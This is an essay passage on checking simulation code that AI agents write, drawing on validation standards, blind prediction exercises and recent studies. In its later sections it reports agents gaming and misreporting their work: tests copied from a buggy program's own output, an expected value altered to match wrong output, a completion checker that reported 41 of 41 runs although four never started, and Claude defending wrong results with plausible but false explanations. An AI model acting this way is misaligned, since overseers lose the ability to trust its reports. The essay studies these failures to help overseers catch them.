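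Engineers reply that they never claimed their models were true, only that they had a measured accuracy for a stated use. Oreskes and colleagues quote hydrologists who similarly say that they do not want certainty and will be satisfied with "engineering confidence". The two sides are closer than they sound, since Oreskes and colleagues ask for neutral language about how precisely and accurately a model fits, and the result of V&V 20 is an error with a range and no verdict.

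One objection to defining validation as adequacy for a specific use is that someone has to decide what counts as adequate. Planners of the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain wanted models adequate for showing compliance with federal regulations, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. Roache objects to the same definition for a different reason. He thinks a validation exercise needs no specific use, because a careful comparison between a turbulence model and an experiment remains informative decades later to people with different purposes. He would measure the accuracy first and let each project decide whether it is enough.

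The engineers' reply works well for a heat sink, which they can test repeatedly under its operating conditions. It is much weaker for a repository that has to last for thousands of years, because every forecast about it is an extrapolation. Fitting today's groundwater measurements shows little about the climate and geology of the distant future.

### When an AI builds the model

Experimental data are valuable to an overseer because the AI did not produce them. An AI can write a bad test or misreport an error estimate, but it cannot change how fast a metal bar cools. Several things can undermine that independence.

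The most useful validation experiments are also the best known. In 1985 Driver and Seegmiller published measurements of turbulent air flowing over a backward-facing step, a sudden drop in the floor that makes the flow separate and reattach further along. Roache cites the measurements as a good basis for validation, and they are in a public database. Language models have almost certainly trained on papers that report them. An AI whose simulation matches these data may have the physics right, or it may have picked the mesh and turbulence model that a paper reported as working. Copying a successful set-up is normal practice and needn't involve any intent to deceive, but the agreement then mostly repeats the earlier paper's result.

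Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *AI CFD Scientist*, gave the comparison with experiment to a system of GPT-5.5 agents that plans flow studies, runs them in OpenFOAM and writes them up. They asked it which of four turbulence models best reproduced the measured flow, but did not supply the measurements. The system calculated impossible negative distances for where the flow rejoins the floor behind the step, and it declined to rank the models. Two other AI systems using GPT-5.5 did rank turbulence models, but without comparing them with any experiment. For the same turbulence model, one calculated that the flow rejoins the floor at 7.76 step heights and the other at 6.95, so their rankings may reflect the mesh as much as the physics.

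Tuning is also far easier for an AI. A hydrologist in 1994 might have adjusted a model a few times against the second half of the data, but an agent can do this hundreds of times overnight. With each score the agent receives, the test data become more like calibration data.

Finally, an AI may record its modelling assumptions only in the code, such as that the air is incompressible, the walls are smooth or a material property is constant. V&V 20 combines the effects of everything the modeller left out into a single model error, so the comparison cannot show which assumption caused it. An overseer can ask for a written list of assumptions before the AI sees any data, and check which ones the experiment does not test.

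### A turbulence model fitted to one hill

The most ambitious task in *AI CFD Scientist* shows why the difference between fitting and predicting matters. Turbulent flow contains eddies too small for a practical mesh, so engineers use a turbulence model to represent their effect, usually as extra viscosity. The Spalart–Allmaras model calculates this viscosity from one additional equation. It does badly on a standard test case, flow over a row of identical hills. The air separates behind each crest and should rejoin the ground 4.7 hill heights downstream, but the model predicts 7.8.

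Somasekharan and colleagues asked their system to change the model to better predict friction along the ground. The system tried 44 versions and scored each against the same 99 reference points. The best version reduced the root-mean-square error by 7.89%, from 0.004297 to 0.003958.

The correction adds a term that strengthens or weakens the extra viscosity in four patches of the flow, centred 6.00, 8.43, 8.69 and 8.86 hill heights along. Each patch has its own strength, position, width and height, which makes sixteen adjustable numbers. Three of the patches are narrow and lie close together, in the region that accounted for about 81% of the original squared error. The system found where the answer was wrong and changed the viscosity there. The patches have names that suggest physical roles, such as "tail damping", but nothing in the formula explains why the viscosity should change at these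 positions.

The reference data are also computed rather than measured. They come from a direct numerical simulation, which uses a mesh fine enough to resolve the eddies and needs no turbulence model. Engineers trust such simulations, often with good reason, but Roache's rule is that "no experimental data means no validation".

The mesh check was also weak. The refined mesh was only about 10% finer near the wall and 5% finer elsewhere, and the friction changed by less than 2%. For a second-order method, a 2% change after a 10% refinement would mean a mesh error of almost 10%. Some of the improvement could therefore come from patches that compensate for mesh error.

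Testing whether the correction predicts anything requires keeping the sixteen numbers fixed and comparing the results with data that were not used to choose them. The easiest test is to check the point where the air rejoins the ground in the same flow. If the correction captures something real, that point should move from 7.8 towards 4.7. Somasekharan and colleagues targeted only friction and do not report whether the point moved closer to 4.7.

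A harder test is the same hill at a different Reynolds number, which measures how strongly a flow's momentum outweighs its viscosity. The correction came from a flow at 5,600. The project already had reference data from another task for the hill at 10,595, where the ordinary Spalart–Allmaras model has an error of 0.003268. Running the frozen correction at 10,595 would show whether it reduces the error there too.

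The hardest test would be hills of another shape, but this correction can hardly be tested on them because its patches sit at fixed distances along one particular hill. A correction that depends on the local flow can at least be run on other shapes. The system also built one of these, following a formula in its instructions that uses the local rates at which the air deforms and rotates. Its best version reduced the error at a Reynolds number of 10,595 by only 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different flows, but much of the patch correction's larger gain may come from the freedom to place patches exactly where they reduced the error for this hill.

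Somasekharan and colleagues tried six follow-up runs, but the step that extracts the wall friction failed on all of them. They classify the result as a "candidate model" and say that nobody has tested it on other shapes or Reynolds numbers. An overseer who read only the headline figure would have a much better impression of the result.

### Predicting before anyone sees the data

A blind prediction exercise prevents tuning by keeping the measurements secret until the modellers have handed in their answers. In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) put a wind turbine ten metres across in a giant NASA wind tunnel and measured it under more than 1,700 conditions. It then invited experts to predict the results for 20 cases. Simms, Schreck and colleagues (2001), in *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*, report what happened when thirty experts from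 18 organisations took part, using 19 modelling tools:

| Conditions | Predicted power, as a share of measured | Predicted blade bending force, as a share of measured |
|---|---|---|
| Steady wind from straight ahead, no stall | 25% to 175% | 85% to 150% |
| Higher wind speeds, blades stalled | 30% to 275% | 60% to 125% |

The top row covers conditions the experts had thought easy. Simms and colleagues open their report by remarking that "we're not as smart as we would like to think we are".

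The spread came from the modellers as well as their tools. Everyone received the same description of the turbine, including many wind-tunnel tests of the blade's cross-section, but they had to decide which tests to use and how to correct the results for a rotating blade. Many of the choices were defensible, and they could change the predicted power a great deal. A modeller who had the measurements could have tried several combinations and reported the one that fitted, as an AI that searches over settings does automatically.

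A blind test works only once on each set of data. NREL planned to use the measurements to tune existing turbine models, but measurements used to tune a model can't then validate it. The results have also been public for 25 years, so an AI could have learned them in training.

New exercises avoid this problem for a while. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a series of them on metal 3D printing, in which a laser melts lines of metal. *Outcomes and Conclusions from the 2018 AM-Bench Measurements, Challenge Problems* (Levine, Lane and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2018 round received 46 blind simulations. NIST's *AMB2025-06 and AMB2025-07 Benchmark Measurements and Challenge Results* (2025) gives the measurements that judges used in a later round.

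Those measurements show why predicting the change in melt depth between two conditions is a better test of a model's physics than predicting each depth separately. The melted track was 175.6 micrometres deep on average when the laser paused for 0.75 milliseconds between lines, and 159.9 when it paused for 5. The standard deviations of individual track depths were 11.2 and 8.2 micrometres. A model that predicted 167 micrometres for both pauses would be within one standard deviation of each average, but would miss the effect of the pause completely.

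A modeller can make a blind prediction without disclosing the method. NIST encourages entrants to describe their modelling approach and assumptions but does not require it, because some methods are proprietary. The overseer of an AI can be stricter and require it to submit a list of its assumptions, its code and a record of every version it tried.

Keeping the test data secret is also imperfect protection. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) points out that even in a blind challenge, the training set can contain data very similar to the test data. *Data-Driven Reduced-Complexity Modeling of Fluid Flows* (2026) announces a challenge for models that forecast turbulent flow, with published training data and withheld test data. An overseer can do the same on a small scale by holding back some of their own measurements, preferably from conditions unlike those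 in the published literature, and letting the AI submit only one prediction. If the AI sees its score and tries again, the next prediction needs to be tested on new data.

### The cost of new measurements

Checking a model against reality often takes as much effort as building it, and can take far more. An overseer can make another manufactured solution in minutes, but a wind-tunnel test takes much longer: NREL convened its advisers in October 1998 and finished testing in May 2000. For a full-scale reactor accident, an experiment may not be possible at any price. AI makes this problem worse because it produces models much faster than laboratories produce data, and each time somebody tunes a new model to an old experiment, that experiment becomes less useful as a test.

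An overseer with money for only one experiment should choose conditions in which rival models make different predictions. The leaking rod and the rod with a higher diffusivity give identical temperatures at half a metre, so even a hundred more readings there would not distinguish them. At one metre they differ by more than seven degrees, and a single reading from a thermometer good to 2 °C would probably be enough if the other uncertainties were small. Finding such conditions takes only computing time, and an AI can do it by building several models that fit the existing data and searching for the conditions where their predictions differ most.

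## Uncertainty, and how much checking a decision needs

The validation uncertainty for the rod included 2 °C from uncertainty in its diffusivity. An engineer gets a figure like that by working out how much an uncertain input can change the output, which is called uncertainty propagation.

A cool box for vaccines makes a small example. Its foam walls are 10 cm thick and the inside is 20 °C colder than the outside, so heat leaks in through each square metre of wall at the rate

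q = kΔT / L

Here k is the foam's thermal conductivity (0.04 watts per metre per degree), ΔT the temperature difference and L the thickness. The leak is 8 watts per square metre. Suppose k is uncertain by 10% and L by 5%. A 10% change in k changes q by 10%, and a 5% change in L changes it by about 5% the other way. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, as they did in the validation uncertainty:

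√(10² + 5²) ≈ 11%

The leak is therefore 8 watts, give or take 0.9 watts, or 11%. Measuring the thickness perfectly would only reduce that uncertainty to 10%, while measuring the conductivity perfectly would reduce it to 5%.

This shortcut works when the output changes roughly in proportion to each input. For larger models, engineers usually sample. The computer draws a value for every uncertain input from its likely range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty of the prediction. The two methods differ slightly even for the cool box. If the cooling unit can handle 10 watts per square metre, the chance of exceeding that limit is 1.3% by the shortcut and 1.7% by sampling, because dividing by an uncertain thickness stretches the upper end of the range of results.

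Sampling takes a long time when each run is slow. For example, a thousand ten-hour runs would take one machine more than a year. Engineers often do a few dozen runs instead, choosing inputs that cover the range evenly. They then fit a fast approximation (an emulator) to the results and sample the emulator, which adds its own error.

### Variation and ignorance

An input can be uncertain because it varies naturally (aleatory uncertainty) or because nobody knows its value (epistemic uncertainty). The arithmetic above is the same for both, but the difference matters to someone making a decision.

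If the foam and its thickness vary from box to box, a 1.7% chance means that about 17 boxes in every 1,000 will leak too much heat. If the boxes are identical but the factory measured them badly, it means there is a 1.7% chance that all 1,000 will leak too much heat.

Real cases are often mixed. Suppose the thickness varies between boxes, while the conductivity is the same in all of them but poorly known. The share of bad boxes then depends on what the conductivity turns out to be:

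| True conductivity | Boxes that leak too much |
|---|---|
| As expected | 0.003% |
| 10% higher | 0.8% |
| 20% higher | 21% |

Averaging over the possible conductivities gives 1.7% again, but this average doesn't show the small chance of a disaster. Testing one piece of foam would largely settle which row applies. More testing would not reduce the variation in thickness, though a better machine might.

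### The model's own error

Sampling varies the inputs and leaves the equations alone. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for the error in the equations. Without a scaling factor that they also included, their formula is:

measurement = program(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions of the experiment, such as the length of the rod, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as its diffusivity. The discrepancy δ is the error that would remain even with the best possible parameters. V&V 20 estimates the model's error at one tested point, whereas δ covers all conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as an unknown smooth function and estimate it from the data together with θ. Their predictions come with a range that allows for the model's error and usually widens away from the tested conditions.

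δ is hard to tell apart from an error in θ. For the leaking rod, an analyst can raise the diffusivity by 14%, as before, and set δ to zero, or keep the diffusivity and set δ to −4.8 °C. The analyst can also raise the diffusivity by 7% and set δ to −2.3 °C. All three choices fit the data equally well, so the split between the two errors depends on what the analyst assumed beforehand about their likely sizes.

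The split affects predictions for other rods. At one metre, the original diffusivity with the same −4.8 °C correction predicts 73.3 °C. That is about two degrees closer to the true 68.1 °C than the higher diffusivity gets, but still 5.2 °C too high, because the model has no term for heat loss. An overseer can at least compare an AI's fitted parameters with handbook values. A diffusivity 14% above the handbook value for that alloy is a reason to ask what the model has left out.

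The discrepancy term can also hide a bug. The program with the spacing bug happens to match the leaking rod, so it seems to need almost no correction.

### A wrong program gives a narrow interval

All of these methods assume that the program solves its equations correctly, which is the least safe assumption to make about code that an AI has just written. Suppose an overseer varies the rod's diffusivity by 5% either way and records the range of results:

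| Program | Middle of the rod after 250 s |
|---|---|
| Exact solution of the model | 35.5 to 39.2 °C |
| Program with the spacing bug | 30.8 to 34.5 °C |

The two ranges are equally wide and don't overlap, but the lower one doesn't look suspicious. The interval only measures how the program's output varies with its inputs, so it doesn't reveal the bug.

Some bugs make the uncertainty interval narrower. If an AI hard-codes the foam's conductivity, k, in the cool box program, changing k in the input file has no effect, and the reported uncertainty falls from 11% to 5% because the program ignores the largest source of uncertainty. The overseer can easily catch this bug by changing one input at a time and checking that the output changes by about as much as a hand calculation predicts. For k, a 10% change should change the output by 10%. This check misses the spacing bug, because raising the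 diffusivity by 5% cools the middle of the rod by 1.8 °C in both the correct program and the faulty one.

An uncertainty interval from an AI-written program is useful only after code verification and a mesh study. Without them, it may be worse than a single number, because people tend to take a range as a sign that someone has already considered what could go wrong.

### Several AI-written versions

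Writing a second program used to take nearly as much work as writing the first. An AI can write ten in an hour, but the spread of their answers is not necessarily a good measure of the uncertainty.

Disagreement between programs is useful. If nine programs put the middle of the rod at 37.3 °C and one puts it at 25 °C, at least one of them is solving a different problem, and the overseer should find out how the programs differ. The majority may be wrong, because the program that gives 25 °C may have included heat loss from the sides, which would make it the only correct one if the sides are bare. Averaging the ten results gives about 36 °C, which is wrong whether the sides are insulated or bare.

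Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the ten answers are not independent. Suppose each of three programs has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong one time in a thousand. If half of that 10% comes from an ambiguity in the request that misleads all three, they are all wrong at least one time in twenty, and may well agree with each other.

Programs written by different people can share errors too. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write a program independently from the same specification. Over a million test inputs, different programs failed on the same input far more often than expected by chance. Versions from one language model probably have more in common than the students did, so agreement between them is weak evidence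 of correctness by itself. Using different models and numerical methods helps with coding mistakes but not with a vague request, since every model works from the same words.

The spread between versions measures something like uncertainty only when experts would accept each version as a reasonable model of the system, as with rival turbulence models. It then shows how much the answer depends on a choice that nobody can yet settle. It is still only a lower limit on the uncertainty, because all the models may omit the same effect.

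### Matching the evidence to the decision

Nobody can afford every check for every simulation. ASME's V&V 40, a standard for medical devices first published in 2018 and now called VVUQ 40, gives engineers a way to decide how much is enough. ASME summarises the principle: the credibility a model needs should match how heavily the decision relies on it and what happens if the decision is wrong. A team using the standard works through these steps, shown here for the cool box:

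1. **Question of interest.** The decision or concern that somebody has to settle, such as whether the vaccines stay cold for a day in summer.
2. **Context of use.** What the model will do towards answering it, and what other evidence there is. The simulation might predict the leak for every size of box, with a test of one size in a hot room.
3. **Model influence.** How much the model counts for compared with that other evidence. The hot-room test lowers it.
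4. **Decision consequence.** How bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong, which here means spoiled vaccines. The team judges this without considering the model at all.
5. **Evidence.** Influence and consequence together make up the model risk. The higher it is, the more the team has to show on verification, validation and uncertainty, and on whether the validation tests resemble the actual use.

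A simulation used to decide whether a box is safe carries the same model risk whether an engineer or an AI wrote it. Authorship does matter in the last step, because an AI-written simulation lacks some of the usual evidence, such as a record of use.

The team can also reduce the simulation's influence on the decision instead of gathering more evidence about the code. If a box costs fifty dollars, testing a few more in the hot room may be cheaper than verifying several thousand lines of unfamiliar code.

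### NASA's standard and the FDA's guidance

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. According to NAFEMS's *I have not failed. I've just found 10,000 ways that won't work*, the standard prescribes the level that each verification and validation activity must reach at each level of risk, while the V&V 40 committee thought that each organisation should take responsibility for judging and communicating its own risk. Sandia's maturity model grades how mature the work on a simulation is but does not link the grade to a decision.

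Fixed levels are harder to argue with, which helps when the party being checked is in a hurry. They suit an agency that runs similar missions for decades, but they would be awkward to apply to AI-written code. The 2008 version of NASA's standard scores a model partly on its history of use and on the qualifications of the people involved. A solver that an AI has just written has no history of use, and it's unclear whose qualifications would count.

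The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes an approach closer to that of V&V 40. Its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), recommends a risk-informed framework for simulations that manufacturers submit as evidence about a device. The guidance covers physics-based and mechanistic models. According to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*, it builds on V&V 40 and excludes standalone machine-learning models. A stress simulation written by an AI would therefore seem to fall within the guidance, because the finished program is still a physics-based model.

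The software vendor ESRD objects to documents of this kind. Its *Trustworthiness in Simulation* argues that compliance shows only that a team carried out suitable activities, and that a fully compliant model can still lack any measure of error in the quantity the decision depends on. ESRD has a commercial interest here, but I think the point is stronger when an AI wrote the simulation. An AI can write a complete credibility report as easily as it writes the solver, so the overseer should give more weight to error bounds and measurements they can check than to a description of the process.

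### The FDA's draft for AI models

The FDA has applied this template to AI. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The first three of its seven steps, credited to V&V 40 in a footnote, are to define the question of interest, define the context of use and assess the model risk. In the other four, the company plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

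Two hypothetical cases show how the rating works. Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of an error are both high, so the model risk is high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial to check how full it is. The consequence of a wrong volume is also high, but the factory measures a sample from each batch as well, so the model's influence is low and the model risk is medium. The agency may request very little information about a low-risk model, but everything on its list and more about a high-risk one.

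The document is still a draft, so companies can read it as the agency's thinking but not as settled policy. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidance issued between January and 20 October 2026, does not include a final version. It does include the final text of ICH M15, an international guideline on using models in drug development, which also rates a model by its influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who had pushed for AI and the agency's chief AI officer have both left, which makes the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority.

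The FDA's drug centre saw more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, so a lack of experience with them is not holding up the draft.

### Standards for AI-written simulation code

None of the standards that ASME listed as published in March 2026 deals with simulation code written by AI. One of them, VVUQ 60.1, is a questionnaire for choosing simulation software. It is more useful to a buyer comparing products than to an overseer checking a program that nobody else has run.

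The committees working on AI mostly treat it as the model whose predictions need testing, not as the author of a program. ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* lists a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70. Kaizer, a nuclear engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission who chairs ASME's work on the subject, proposes a way to assess learned models in the talk *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) also write about models that learn from data, and warn in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* that good practice has lagged behind their use. NIST's *Outline Proposed Zero Draft Standard AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation* outlines a proposed standard for testing AI systems in general. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *CDER plans new guidance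 on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* that the FDA's drug centre plans guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations.

These efforts leave a gap, but it is smaller than it first appears. A finite element program written by an AI is ordinary software, so the existing standards for solids, fluids and devices apply to it. The standards lack questions about how the program was written. An overseer would want to know who wrote the request, who checked the equations against it, whether the AI could see the tests, and how many versions it discarded before this one.

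### A classroom plot and a knee implant

A physics teacher asks an AI for a program that plots the cooling rod. A company asks an AI to simulate the tibial tray of a knee replacement, the metal plate that sits on top of the shinbone. Trays come in several sizes, and testing each one for fatigue is slow, so the company wants to test only the size most likely to break. ASME published a worked example of V&V 40 on this kind of problem, though it did not involve AI.

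| | Classroom plot | Knee implant |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | How does a rod cool? | Do all sizes of tray survive repeated loading? |
| Context of use | Illustrates a formula in the textbook | Picks the size for the laboratory test |
| Model influence | Low, as the class has the formula | Medium, as the test follows but covers only the chosen size |
| Decision consequence | A confused student | A tray breaks inside a patient |
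| Model risk | Low | Medium to high |

For the plot, the teacher can compare one point with the formula. If the middle is near 37.3 °C after 250 seconds and the curve flattens towards 0 °C, the program is good enough. A manufactured solution would take longer to set up than the lesson justifies.

The implant needs most of the checks in the earlier sections. An engineer checks that the equations, loads and supports match the request. The overseer tests the solver with a manufactured solution chosen after the AI has submitted the code, and refines the mesh around the point of highest stress in each size. Then the company glues strain gauges to the smallest and largest trays and compares the readings with the simulation.

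Only the ranking of the sizes matters, so some errors are harmless. If the load in the program is 5% too high, every stress rises by 5% and the ranking stays the same. An error that affects the sizes differently can change the ranking. Suppose the load should sit further out on a larger tray, but the program keeps it in one place. The larger trays then look stronger than they are, and the laboratory tests the wrong one. Neither a manufactured solution nor a mesh study would reveal this error, because the solver is correct. The strain gauges on the largest tray would, as long as whoever sets up the bench puts the load where it belongs and doesn't copy the position from the program.

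The interval also affects the choice of which size to test. If the simulation gives 310 megapascals for one size and 302 for another, with a numerical uncertainty of 3% on each, the results don't show which is worse. A finer mesh might separate them, but testing both is simplest.

These ratings hold only for the stated use. If the company later drops the laboratory test and relies on the simulation alone, the influence becomes high, and the program has to predict when a tray will break, not just rank the sizes. The classroom program is even easier to put to a new use. A student could copy it to choose a heater for a greenhouse pipe, though only one person has checked it, at one point, for a rod with no heat loss.

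## When the AI writes its own tests

Every check so far compares the program with something its author did not produce, such as an exact solution, a manufactured solution that the overseer chose, or a thermometer reading. In classical practice, authors are expected to test their own code, but the right answers must come from elsewhere. For example, *GEM-PIC-RZ* (2026) describes a program for simulating plasma whose developers first compared each building block with references that do not depend on any simulation code. In one test, the program calculated that a strong electric field would ionise 2.294% of the hydrogen atoms, and a formula gives 2.288%.

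An AI agent usually writes tests along with the program, and the quickest source of an expected answer is the program itself. Suppose an agent has written the rod program with the spacing bug. It runs the program, gets 32.6 °C in the middle after 250 seconds, and writes a test that requires 32.6 °C. It might add some of the other tests below:

| Test of the rod program | Correct program (37.1 °C) | Program with the spacing bug (32.6 °C) |
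|---|---|---|
| Middle is at 32.6 °C | fails | passes |
| Ends stay at 0 °C and the curve is symmetrical | passes | passes |
| Middle is within 10 °C of the exact solution | passes | passes |
| Middle is within 1 °C of the exact solution | passes | fails |

A useful test passes the correct program and fails the faulty one, and only the last test does both. The first does the reverse, so it will start to fail when somebody fixes the bug. Programmers write such tests on purpose to notice when a program's output changes, but these tests are no evidence that the original output was right.

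### Tests copied from the program's own output

The cosmic microwave background is light left over from the early universe, and its spectrum is almost exactly that of a perfect black body. Energy released early on, for example by decaying particles, would have distorted the spectrum slightly. *spectroxide* (Baker, Liu and Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes a program that calculates these distortions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the whole program, about 14,500 lines of Rust and 400 tests. The three physicists chose what to model, supplied papers to work from and compared plots of the results with published ones, but they rarely read the code.

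The physicists describe five physics bugs that passed the full test suite. The largest was in bremsstrahlung, the light that electrons emit when ions deflect them. Claude had divided the emission rate by the electron density once too often, which made the emission about 10¹¹ times too weak. The bug passed 375 tests because every test sensitive to bremsstrahlung took its expected value from the program's own output. Simulations of heating did not reveal it either, because another process emits most of the light there. The physicists found the bug when they simulated adding photons directly and compared the results with published ones.

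Checking the units would have caught the bug sooner. In the program's units, the emission rate should be a pure number, but the extra division gave it units of volume. Baker and his co-authors later told Claude to check the units of every rate before trusting its value, and noticed fewer and milder physics bugs afterwards.

The second bug was in the balance between emission and absorption. When light is in equilibrium with the electrons, they absorb it exactly as fast as they emit it, so the net rate has to be zero. The correct formula contains the factor

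1 − n(eˣ − 1)

Here x is the photon energy relative to the temperature, and n measures the number of photons at that energy. For a black body, n is 1/(eˣ − 1), which makes the correct factor zero. Claude had written 1 − n instead. At x = 1, n is 0.58, so the program's factor is 0.42 and the electrons keep emitting light they should be reabsorbing. As a result, the program calculated a distortion of 0.66 per unit of added energy instead of about 1.16.

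In two more bugs, the program put energy back into the spectrum in the wrong form. In one, electrons absorbed low-energy photons, which should have heated the electrons and then distorted the rest of the spectrum. Claude's code instead returned the energy as a uniform rise in temperature. This kept the total energy right but gave the spectrum the wrong shape, so a test of energy conservation could not detect the mistake.

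The fifth bug completely switched off the distortion that arises because matter cools faster than light as the universe expands. This distortion is thousands of times smaller than the ones in the test suite, so the bug made no visible difference to any output. One of the physicists found the bug while reviewing the draft of their paper, because the equation for the electron temperature in the appendix made no sense.

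Baker and colleagues then had Claude fix the equation and asked separate AI agents to audit the fix. The agents reported no remaining issues, but the calculated distortion still disagreed with published tables from CosmoTherm, the established program in the field. Claude dismissed the difference as expected behaviour until a physicist checked the electron temperature directly and found it was wrong too. The cause was a second bug in the same equation.

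Claude defended wrong results, as it did in the graphene project. It said that bremsstrahlung was missing because the other process always dominates, and that the value of 0.66 was low because the early universe had smoothed out more of the distortion. Both explanations were plausible but wrong. The physicists had more success when they told fresh agents that somebody else had written the code and asked for a critical rebuttal. These agents found real bugs, including a mismatch between two energy calculations, but also raised false alarms.

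### A checklist copied from the work

The same mistake can affect a check of whether the work is complete. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to carry out 15 computational research projects each, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The scientists who proposed the projects also set the conditions for success, and none of the 135 submissions met all the conditions for its project.

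In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the script that launched the runs included only one of the settings for those families. The agent then wrote a program to check that every run had finished. The program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. The agent relied on this checker in later reviews of its own work.

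In another project, an agent reproduced an older method for choosing measurements and found that it did worse than choosing them at random, which contradicted the original paper. The agent noted that it had to debug this, but its experiments did not explain the result. It described the problem in its report and finished, with all 37 of its own verification checks passing.

Kim and colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found lenient checking of this kind in 58 of them. No submission succeeded, so they couldn't compare these with successful runs, and the figure doesn't show how much the lenient checking contributed to the failures.

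### How 249 wrong programs passed their authors' checks

Measuring how often this happens requires many tasks with known answers. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 finite element tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends, how a metal bar hardens as it stretches, or how a solid block vibrates. Each task was to write a Python function from a detailed specification. They compared the function's output with a reference program's on inputs the model had not seen.

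Six of the models also worked as agents, which could run their code, test it and revise it before submitting. They made 1,020 attempts, and 677 were correct. Another 94 ended without a submission, mostly because the agent used up its token budget. The remaining 249 were wrong, so about 27% of the programs an overseer would have received were faulty. The agent had run some kind of check in all 249 cases.

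Hamdi and his co-authors sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six categories. A case can belong to more than one:

| Weakness | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor coverage | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration solver only on a cube lined up with the axes. It failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Generic checks | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took a symmetrical stiffness matrix and correct rigid motion as proof that its solver was right. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
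| Error shared by test and code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both. |
| Test altered to fit | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| Untested late change | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version produced impossible negative values. |
| Loose assertion | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so a solver that always returned zero would have passed. |

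The cube, like flow along a straight pipe, is a weak test because some mistakes don't affect the result. A finite element program uses a matrix to map each element of the mesh onto a standard shape. For a cube lined up with the axes, only the diagonal entries of that matrix are nonzero, so a mistake in how the program handles the other entries has no effect. Generic checks are weak because many wrong programs pass them. More than half of the cases had both problems.

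Adding more tests does not help when the program and its tests share an error. Suppose a metal bar has a stiffness of 200 gigapascals and a hardening modulus of 50. The modulus relates the stress to only the permanent part of the stretch, so once the bar yields, the stress rises by 200 × 50 / (200 + 50) = 40 gigapascals per unit of total stretch. If the AI misreads the modulus as the slope of stress against total stretch, and uses 50 in both the program and the test, the two will agree exactly for any bar and any load.

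The shares are approximate, because language models did the sorting. Three models labelled each case separately, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where they disagreed about any label. The three models agreed only moderately on the two most common categories. The shares also cover only failures. Agents that wrote correct programs may have tested them just as poorly, but nobody has checked.

Some models are much better at writing programs than at testing them. In a separate experiment, Hamdi and colleagues asked all 15 models to write tests, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every deliberately faulty one. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate for programs, 87.1%, but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. On two versions of the plate problem, it wrote a correct program in all five attempts but no successful tests. GPT-5.6 Luna did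 better at testing, with success rates of 54.1% for programs and 74.3% for tests. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model that writes good code also writes good tests.

### Right once, or right every time

The benchmark also measures how consistently a model succeeds, using two scores with confusingly similar names. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct. Pass³ is the chance that all three are. Hamdi and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated both scores from every possible choice of three runs among the five:

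| Correct runs out of five | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

For example, if three of five runs are correct, any choice of three includes at least one correct run, but only one of the ten possible choices has all three correct.

Pass@3 is relevant to an overseer who can generate three programs and has an independent way to tell which is right, while Pass³ is relevant to one who must accept whatever program arrives. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent in a simple setup, scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³, and the gap is the benefit of having a reliable check.

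Three attempts by the same model are also not independent. Claude Opus 5 was right in 85.9% of its individual runs, so if failures were spread evenly over the tasks, all three attempts would succeed only about 63% of the time. The actual score is higher because the failures cluster on a few hard tasks, where a second or third attempt helps much less. On one task, which asks for the mathematical functions that describe a bending triangular element, only 4 of 75 answers from the 15 models were correct.

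Letting a model run its own code does not always make it more consistent. For GPT-5.6 Luna, doing so raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6%, but Pass³ fell slightly, from 38.8% to 38.2%.

### A tester that cannot see the source

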